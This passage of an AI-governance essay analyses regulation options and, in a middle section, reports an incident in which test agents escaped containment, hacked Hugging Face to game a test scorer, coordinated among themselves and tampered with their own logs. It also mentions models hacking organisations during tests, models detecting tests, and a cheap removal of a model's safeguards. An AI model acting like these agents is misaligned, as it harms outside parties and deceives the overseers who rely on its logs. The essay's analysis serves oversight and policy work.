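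The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's views normally vary). A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from 3.7 points in the intended direction to 1.6 points in the opposite direction.

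The effect was small partly because there were few opportunities for persuasion. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end 40% had still heard nothing about basic income. More exposure didn't seem to help much either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the effect on their views was no larger.

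People who received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that used more forceful arguments would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that a few weeks of subtle hints can transform opinion, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a decade of use. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive. They also chose an issue on which views should be fairly easy to change, so the effect on a more divisive issue might be even smaller.

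Even a small effect could matter if it pushed everyone the same way. The biases of ten different chatbots might roughly cancel out, but one dominant chatbot that moved 1% of voters from one side to the other would change the margin by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. This resembles the hospitals' problem, with a shared bias instead of a shared flaw. Such a bias is easier to monitor than most accumulative harms because a chatbot persuades people through its answers, and auditors can ask it the same questions every month and compare them.

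## Self-assessment by developers and the limits of supervision

Outside auditors can test a public chatbot, but not a model that a company uses only internally. For internal models, the public depends on the developer to find the risks, report them honestly and act on them. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both rely on developers in this way. They are forms of management-based regulation, in which firms plan and run their own risk controls.

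### The case for letting firms manage their own risks

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum argue that AI developers should assess the risks of their own systems under supervision. They reason that guardrails work on a road because engineers know where it goes, whereas nobody knows how AI will develop. They prefer a leash, meaning that developers have room to explore as long as someone supervises them.

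Their main reason is that AI is too varied for one set of fixed rules. Software that looks for skin cancer fails in different ways from software that drives a car, and people can use a single general-purpose model for both medical research and writing code. Regulators also know less about these systems than the firms that build them, so their rules can backfire. For example, a ban on using data about race, meant to prevent discrimination, could stop developers from noticing when a model picks up the same pattern from postcodes.

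Under management-based regulation, a firm must write down what its system is for and how it might fail, choose tests and safeguards, check whether they work, and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can then inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked Uber for more night-time testing before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They would keep fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

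There is some evidence that the approach works in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to make safety plans. This evidence is more relevant to AI developers than evidence about restaurant inspections, because the firms were managing their own risks. But officials can measure air pollution and bacteria in juice independently of a firm's plan, whereas AI regulators have no such measure for the risk of losing control of a model.

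Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions" and write plans that change nothing. Oversight needs an inspector who can understand what the firm did, honest reporting by the firm, and penalties large enough to affect the firm's behavior.

### What is known about developers' risk management

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes risk management at AI companies as more organised than before. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set their thresholds and what a company must do when a model crosses one. Most of this risk management is still voluntary.

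The report's conclusions about how well these practices work are much less certain, because there is little evidence on most of them from outside the laboratory. Safeguards against harmful requests have become harder to get round, but people can still sometimes do so by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

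The practices may work, but given this lack of evidence, a regulator can check whether a company followed its framework without learning whether doing so made anyone safer. An incident in July 2026 provided unusually detailed evidence about one company's controls.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, much of the activity came from a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public, also took part. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, but had not intended them to attack anyone.

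*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. However, the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems properly, and they spent most of their effort on making the scorer accept those answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

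The timeline below combines Forlini's account with the one by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop. |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face. |
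| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |

Coglianese and Crum's claim that firms know their systems best is true of the first two entries. No outside regulator could have known in May that the models were getting out. OpenAI knew, but nobody stopped the test, and by mid-July the company knew so little about what its agents were doing that it asked their victim whether it had been affected too. OpenAI accepts that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

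OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The models therefore had weaker controls inside the company than customers' models have, even though they included its most capable research system. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and is isolating models under test more securely.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had also hacked into three other organisations during testing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases at the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. Most were presumably far less serious, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe case of its kind that the company has found in its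 own models.

### What the rules required of OpenAI

| | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks from models placed on the EU market, including during their development. The duty is disputed for models used only internally. | Keep covered models secure and track serious incidents. | Report serious incidents involving covered models without undue delay. |
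| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess the risks of internal use and send the state summaries. | Follow the framework. | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. |
| New York | Nothing, because the RAISE Act had not taken effect. | Nothing. | Nothing. |
| China | Nothing under the generative AI measures, which exclude research and internal use. | Nothing under those measures. | Nothing under those measures. |

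California's SB 53 deals most directly with what happened, since it requires large developers to assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. But it lets them decide what to do about that risk. If OpenAI's framework allowed the on-call staff to continue the test after the June alert, the law did not forbid it.

It is also unclear whether the attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. There are no reports that it killed or injured anyone. The best argument that it qualified is that the agents deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a test that measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, or that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after finding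 the evidence. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 23 July.

A Chinese developer could have run the same test without the approval that a public chatbot needs, and China's guidance on models that break out of test environments is voluntary.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody sells?

OpenAI had not released the model that played the largest part, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and calls the question open.

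The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On a natural reading, that covers a company that builds an AI agent and gives it to its own engineers in Paris. Pistillo finds that the Act might also cover systems whose deployers are in the EU or whose output people use there. It is harder to argue that the Act covers a test that an American company runs in California, on its own computers and for its own staff.

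The duties on systemic risk raise a further difficulty because they apply to models, and the Act refers to placing models "on the market", not to putting them into service. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation) partly closes this gap. If a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model counts as being on the market. But the recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps staff book meeting rooms would qualify, but one that writes much of the code for the company's next chatbot might not.

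Two exemptions in the Act favour developers. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers thought the research exemption put testing outside the Act's scope.

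Pistillo tries to reconcile these provisions. On this reading, the Act covers a model once a company starts using it internally, unless the company made it and uses it only for scientific research, while testing before internal use is exempt. If a company tests a model in March and its engineers start using it to write commercial software in April, the Act applies from April. This reading is sensible, but it may not bring the Hugging Face incident under the Act, because the models were being tested when they escaped. Much would depend on whether OpenAI was already using the research model for other work.

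The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The agents certainly reached real systems, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in an artificial environment, and it would be odd if a failure of containment legally turned a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The Commission has a firmer basis for action with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the whole life of a model that a company places on the EU market, including development before release. The Commission can therefore ask how OpenAI contained Sol during testing, even though Sol played the smaller part.

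Whether the Act covers models that are only used internally will matter more as companies keep powerful models to themselves for longer. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and companies now use their models to help design new ones. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they never released it. They can't be sure that it is inside the Act either, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can treat the model as outside the Act until a court rules otherwise. SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly naming internal use.

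### Who inside the company owns the risk

On 27 June the decision to continue the test fell to on-call staff. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice is meant to make clear who is responsible for such decisions. A European Commission report published in October 2026 interprets the commitment's three measures. Companies must define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

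The first measure divides responsibility into four parts. In a company testing a model's hacking skills, they might work like this:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board learns that models have been reaching the internet and asks what managers are doing about it.
- **Ownership.** The head of the research team decides whether the test continues and answers for the result.
- **Support and monitoring.** A separate risk team helps the researchers and watches how well they manage the danger.
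- **Assurance.** Auditors check that the alarms and the procedures for responding to them work, and report to the board.

The resources must include staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team can't monitor much if it can't see the agents' logs or has no computers to analyse thousands of them.

The arrangement could have helped in June by sending the alert to somebody with the authority and incentive to stop the test. Naming one responsible agent also helped the AI teams in the sepsis experiment. But OpenAI had signed the Code before the incident, so a commitment to assign responsibility was evidently not enough. All four groups may also work for a company that wants its next model finished quickly, and an internal auditor who finds a broken alarm can't make the board pay to repair it.

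### The EU's first enforcement steps

The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's three main powers as a sequence. It can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding.

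A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give access for these evaluations and how the Commission chooses the experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can interview companies' staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the office very cooperative before August but says it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

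JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about their incidents and voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote in October that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the scientific panel that advises the Commission held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

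By late November the Commission had sent both companies follow-up questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies' answers on that point will be difficult to check, especially if their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine for either incident.

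### Enough inspectors?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office as a whole had 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

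Some news coverage, such as McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, gave the impression that the EU had already added 38 people, but Soares found that these posts were still a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

So many models are above or near the EU's compute threshold that the unit probably has less than one evaluator per model, although it can concentrate on the most capable ones and bring in experts. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives some idea of the work involved. The reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand one week of the agents' activity. They had about 1,300 transcripts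 of what the agents did and thought, and wrote 91 pages.

The new powers make inspectors less dependent on companies' goodwill. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission could now fine a company for refusing.

### Honest reports and real penalties

OpenAI was fairly open once it knew what had happened. It accepted responsibility within about a day of finding the evidence, let outsiders read its agents' reasoning, and published a 37-page report that included the warnings it had missed.

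Even an honest company can report only what it knows. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered its own part in it, so even a candid report from OpenAI to a regulator in the second week of July would have omitted the attack. And if agents alter the logs of what they did, the staff who write the company's reports may rely on false records. Both problems also affect regulators who depend on developers' documents.

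Penalties are more promising, at least as written. The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for breaching the Act as for refusing to give information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission could therefore fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for withholding documents that prove a breach, or for the breach itself. This removes one reason to withhold documents, but a company might still hide one if it thought no outsider would learn it existed.

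A penalty also has to be credible. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump said that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases soon after getting similar powers over large online platforms, but none led to a fine in the first year, so a slow start would not be unusual.

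### Are the Commission's powers sufficient?

The Commission thinks it has the tools it needs. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Asked whether the AI Act offered any means of dealing with the incidents, he said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

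These powers are strong over a model on sale in the EU but much weaker over the research model that played the largest part in the attack, because the Commission can't recall a model that was never on sale. It could threaten to restrict the company's other products, but it would need to show that those products broke the rules or posed a serious systemic risk themselves.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about how much computation they used and how their models performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

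Their case for verification is convincing, and it is consistent with the argument for management-based regulation, since Coglianese and Crum also want audits by regulators or other outsiders. Computation is easier to check than test results because officials can estimate it from the hardware. To check a test result, they need access to the model and people who can repeat the test.

METR wants companies to log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent investigators examine the most serious ones. The review of the Hugging Face attack shows why such investigations would be useful, since it corrected the early account of what the agents were trying to do. But OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes most of the attack but neither the discovery in late May nor the decision of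 27 June, when people at OpenAI could still have prevented it. An investigator appointed by the Commission could start with those two events, but only if the AI Act applies to the test.

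## Liability, licensing, bans and other ways to govern AI

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July attack without anyone first deciding whether the AI Act covers an internal test. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, so no official has to forecast the harm or approve a plan for avoiding it. It also gives companies a financial reason to prevent accidents if they expect to pay for them.

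In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) propose making liability the main way to regulate AI. They object that the AI Act starts from a vast range of possible harms, which suits toys and machinery better than a technology with so many uses. Under their proposal, a company whose system broke the law would need to know what data it had used and how to retrain the system to fix the problem. They would also divide liability between developers and deployers according to what caused the failure. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants might fail because job titles changed after its training, or because applicants learned to hide flattering text in their CVs.

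In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) also argues that lawsuits should be central to governing AI, and rejects the view that they should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Many places already apply this rule to people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite.

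Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the AI caused their injury. If criminals used three companies' chatbots to plan an attack on a hospital, the hospital might never learn which chatbot had enabled the attack.

### Proposals in Europe and the United States

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make causation easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could sometimes have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

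The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to compensate people when a defective product causes death, injury, property damage or loss of data. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased tool will have to rely on other laws.

In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems much like other products. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Act would let courts infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm. It would also let state attorneys general sue, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This would help when each victim has lost too little to sue.

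Two other bills address damage caused by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when their agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers that publish their models' specifications, and leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for the advice they give with AI.

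Congress has passed none of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan to take up the subject after January.

### When the damage exceeds the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year.

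Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It is worth buying because it prevents $500 million of expected damage a year. But it saves the uninsured company only $50 million a year, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Compulsory insurance could change this. The table assumes that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. All the numbers are invented.

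| Insurance | What the $200 million safeguard saves the company each year |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| $20 billion, with a lower premium for the safeguard | $150 million |
| $100 billion, with a lower premium for the safeguard | $500 million |
| $100 billion, but the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works | Nothing |

The last row shows moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. With full insurance, the company no longer risks even its own $10 billion. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if insurers can judge safeguards and reward good ones.

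Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers regulated their customers well or badly. Some audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but that this won't happen through the market alone. Governments would have to require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement, because that developer would be insuring itself.

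### What insurers can cover

Insurers already cover some losses from AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against AI models losing accuracy as the world changes, while other insurers have added clauses that exclude AI. The study relies on what insurers say publicly, so it can't show which claims they would pay.

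Leung and colleagues list six conditions for an insurable risk. Three of them are that the insurer can estimate the risk's probability and severity, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that losses are independent, so that many customers are unlikely to suffer them at once. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI may not meet any of these three conditions.

The 100 hospitals described earlier show why insurers need failures to be independent. Suppose one company insures them all, each failure costs $10 million, and the insurer keeps $50 million in reserve. If the hospitals use different tools, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, claims will exceed the reserve about once in 1,900 years. If they share one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer will owe $1 billion about once a century. The average yearly claim is $10 million in both cases, but the reserve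 is adequate only in the first. Leung and colleagues regard this dependence on a few models as the only truly new problem for insurers in their survey.

Insurance also requires the forecast that liability was supposed to avoid. If an insurer can't tell whether the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1% or 0.1%, it can't tell whether to charge $1 billion or $100 million. It may have a stronger incentive than a regulator to estimate the chance accurately, since its own money is at stake, but it has no better data.

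### Charging for disasters in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking such a catastrophe, so that the company pays for some of the expected harm in advance.

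Suppose the $10 billion developer also causes one $20 million accident a year on average. Its expected liability for the disaster is $900 million less than the expected damage, so a court would need to add about $900 million to the award for each $20 million accident. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the court would need to add $90 million.

A judge or jury would have to choose between those figures, and they are less qualified to do so than the experts who disagreed so widely earlier. American law would also rule out the larger figure, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

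A subtler difficulty, which Weil accepts in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that a company could work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. The public would then lose the warnings that small accidents provide, while the larger danger remained. Weil proposes setting the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. This is the right principle, but it requires courts to understand how the two risks are connected.

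### Proof of safety before release

Under licensing, a developer must persuade an official body that its product is safe enough before anyone uses it, as makers of drugs and nuclear reactors must. This addresses a weakness of management-based regulation, under which a company can write a poor safety plan, follow it and still release its model. China already requires approval for public chatbots. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that advanced developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, according to Reason (2025).

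The trouble is that no practical amount of testing may be enough. If a model fails with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If an event has a small probability p of occurring in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials falls below 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect is therefore good evidence that the effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous help less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about 3 million tests in which it gave none. Even at a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered a billion requests a day could give dangerous help 1,000 times a day.

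Even 3 million tests would prove this only if they resembled real use. Drug regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses at particular doses, so trials can resemble the way it will be used. A chatbot, unlike a medicine, faces people who study its test results to find ways to misuse it, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and two colleagues have argued that testing before release can't identify all the risks of AI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Ho urged lawmakers to combine early checks with reports of harm after release. Drug regulators do the same, because rare side effects often appear only when millions of people take a medicine.

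Licensing can also protect established companies. If preparing an application cost $50 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. If that left fewer companies in the market, more hospitals and employers would depend on the same few models.

### America's improvised licences

The United States came close to licensing AI models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to switch it off, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. The government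 lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

The administration then set up a framework for new models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A secret standard has the drawbacks of a licence without one of its main benefits, because developers can't prepare to meet it and the public can't judge whether it is strict enough.

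Thomas wants to replace these arrangements with a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Every frontier developer would have to join. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for use only by the developer's own staff, which would close the gap the AI Act may leave for internal models. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, a salary Congress doesn't allow for civil servants. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund it.

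Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, support the general idea, which raises the concern that large developers would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas would give most seats on the board to people with no business ties to the industry, and would let the government decide which companies must join. If the body failed to write a rule when asked, the government could impose its own. These protections are sensible, but the board could still depend on the industry's engineers to explain the risks.

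The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants government examiners to do the main checks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also proposes an emergency power to halt a model's development or use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Senators negotiating a separate bill also want a power to block unsafe models, but Stan reports that they disagree about who should run the tests.

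### Red lines

A ban prohibits a practice regardless of its benefits, as the AI Act does with scraping images of faces to build a recognition database. Under a ban, a company can't justify a violation of rights as an acceptable risk, and an inspector only has to show that the company engaged in the banned practice, not how likely it was to harm anyone.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines left the choice of lines to governments, but supporters suggested bans on practices such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

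A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. It is therefore closer to a licence with a very demanding test than to a permanent red line, because someone would still have to judge when the risk had become low enough.

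Both proposals need limits that an inspector can apply. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, asks whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a program for training models, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Banning such uses would stop a good deal of ordinary engineering, but if they were allowed, a company could automate its research one permitted step at a time.

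A ban on superintelligence has a similar problem with timing. Nobody can test whether a model outperforms all humans until it exists, and by then the company has already broken the ban. Regulators would have to stop training earlier, perhaps at a certain amount of computation. That limit would be easier to verify, but it would have the same weaknesses as other compute thresholds.

Bans work better when the forbidden thing is visible in a finished product, as with a "nudification" app, which an official can open to see what it does. The dangers that most worry the signatories are harder to see. Still, if the signatories are right about the stakes, an imperfect ban that delayed superintelligence might be worth having.

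### Regulating the company or the technology

Some proposals keep risk control but change what it applies to. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that oversight of frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

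Some supporters of regulating AI developers as whole companies compare them with banks. A batch of pills doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so it makes sense to approve each drug. But a bank's mistakes can quickly make a safe account risky, so regulators watch the whole bank. An AI developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Rules about single large models would miss these risks.

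The approach also avoids some awkward definitions. Under a rule that applies to each new model, lawyers must decide whether an update makes an old model new, and whether computation from failed training runs counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models, and report major decisions between those reports.

A company might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to spot. A small company with a dangerous model is a harder case. The developer in the earlier example, which copied the abilities of Llama 3.1 405B, would need only about $3 million of computation at 2024 prices, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan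 admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread this widely.

California and New York already combine a threshold for the model with one for the company. ARI's plan does too, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs.

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin go further by calling for governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development. One of their reasons is an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train. The model had refused to help people obtain a deadly influenza virus, but without the safeguards it gave step-by-step advice. Rules about how AI is used would apply to the person who sought the virus, probably too late, but not to the company that released a model with such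 weak safeguards.

Arbel and colleagues also point out that models develop abilities their makers didn't plan, so a regulator who waits for a product may start too late. But "AI" covers spam filters as well as frontier models, and a precautionary rule for the whole technology would burden both. Officials could avoid this by sorting systems first, but if they sorted them by danger, they would be using risk tiers again.

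### Preparing for failure

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience (limiting the damage when something goes wrong) over rules that depend on identifying dangers before release. They think officials are badly placed to identify those dangers. They see liability as better suited to AI, but worry that causation is hard to prove and that liability could discourage useful technology.

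Unlike rules for developers, resilience works even against models that no regulator controls. In the earlier ransomware example, if backups reduced the hospital's chance of failing to restore its files from 20% to 5%, the risk of a successful attack would fall by three-quarters, whichever model the criminals used.

But backups can't bring back a patient who died while the computers were down, and there is no recovery from human extinction. Resilience may also fail against slow harms. If people gradually lost control of their governments, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would lose the institutions they needed to recover. Relying on resilience can also shift the cost from those who create a danger to those who face it, since hospitals would pay for better backups while developers kept their profits.

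Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that societies need working hospitals and secure power grids in any case. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate developers, also support massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread. They add that defenders will probably need the most capable models themselves.

### Who still has to judge the risk

All these approaches leave someone with a judgement about risk, but they give it to different people at different times.

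| Approach | Who judges the risk | When |
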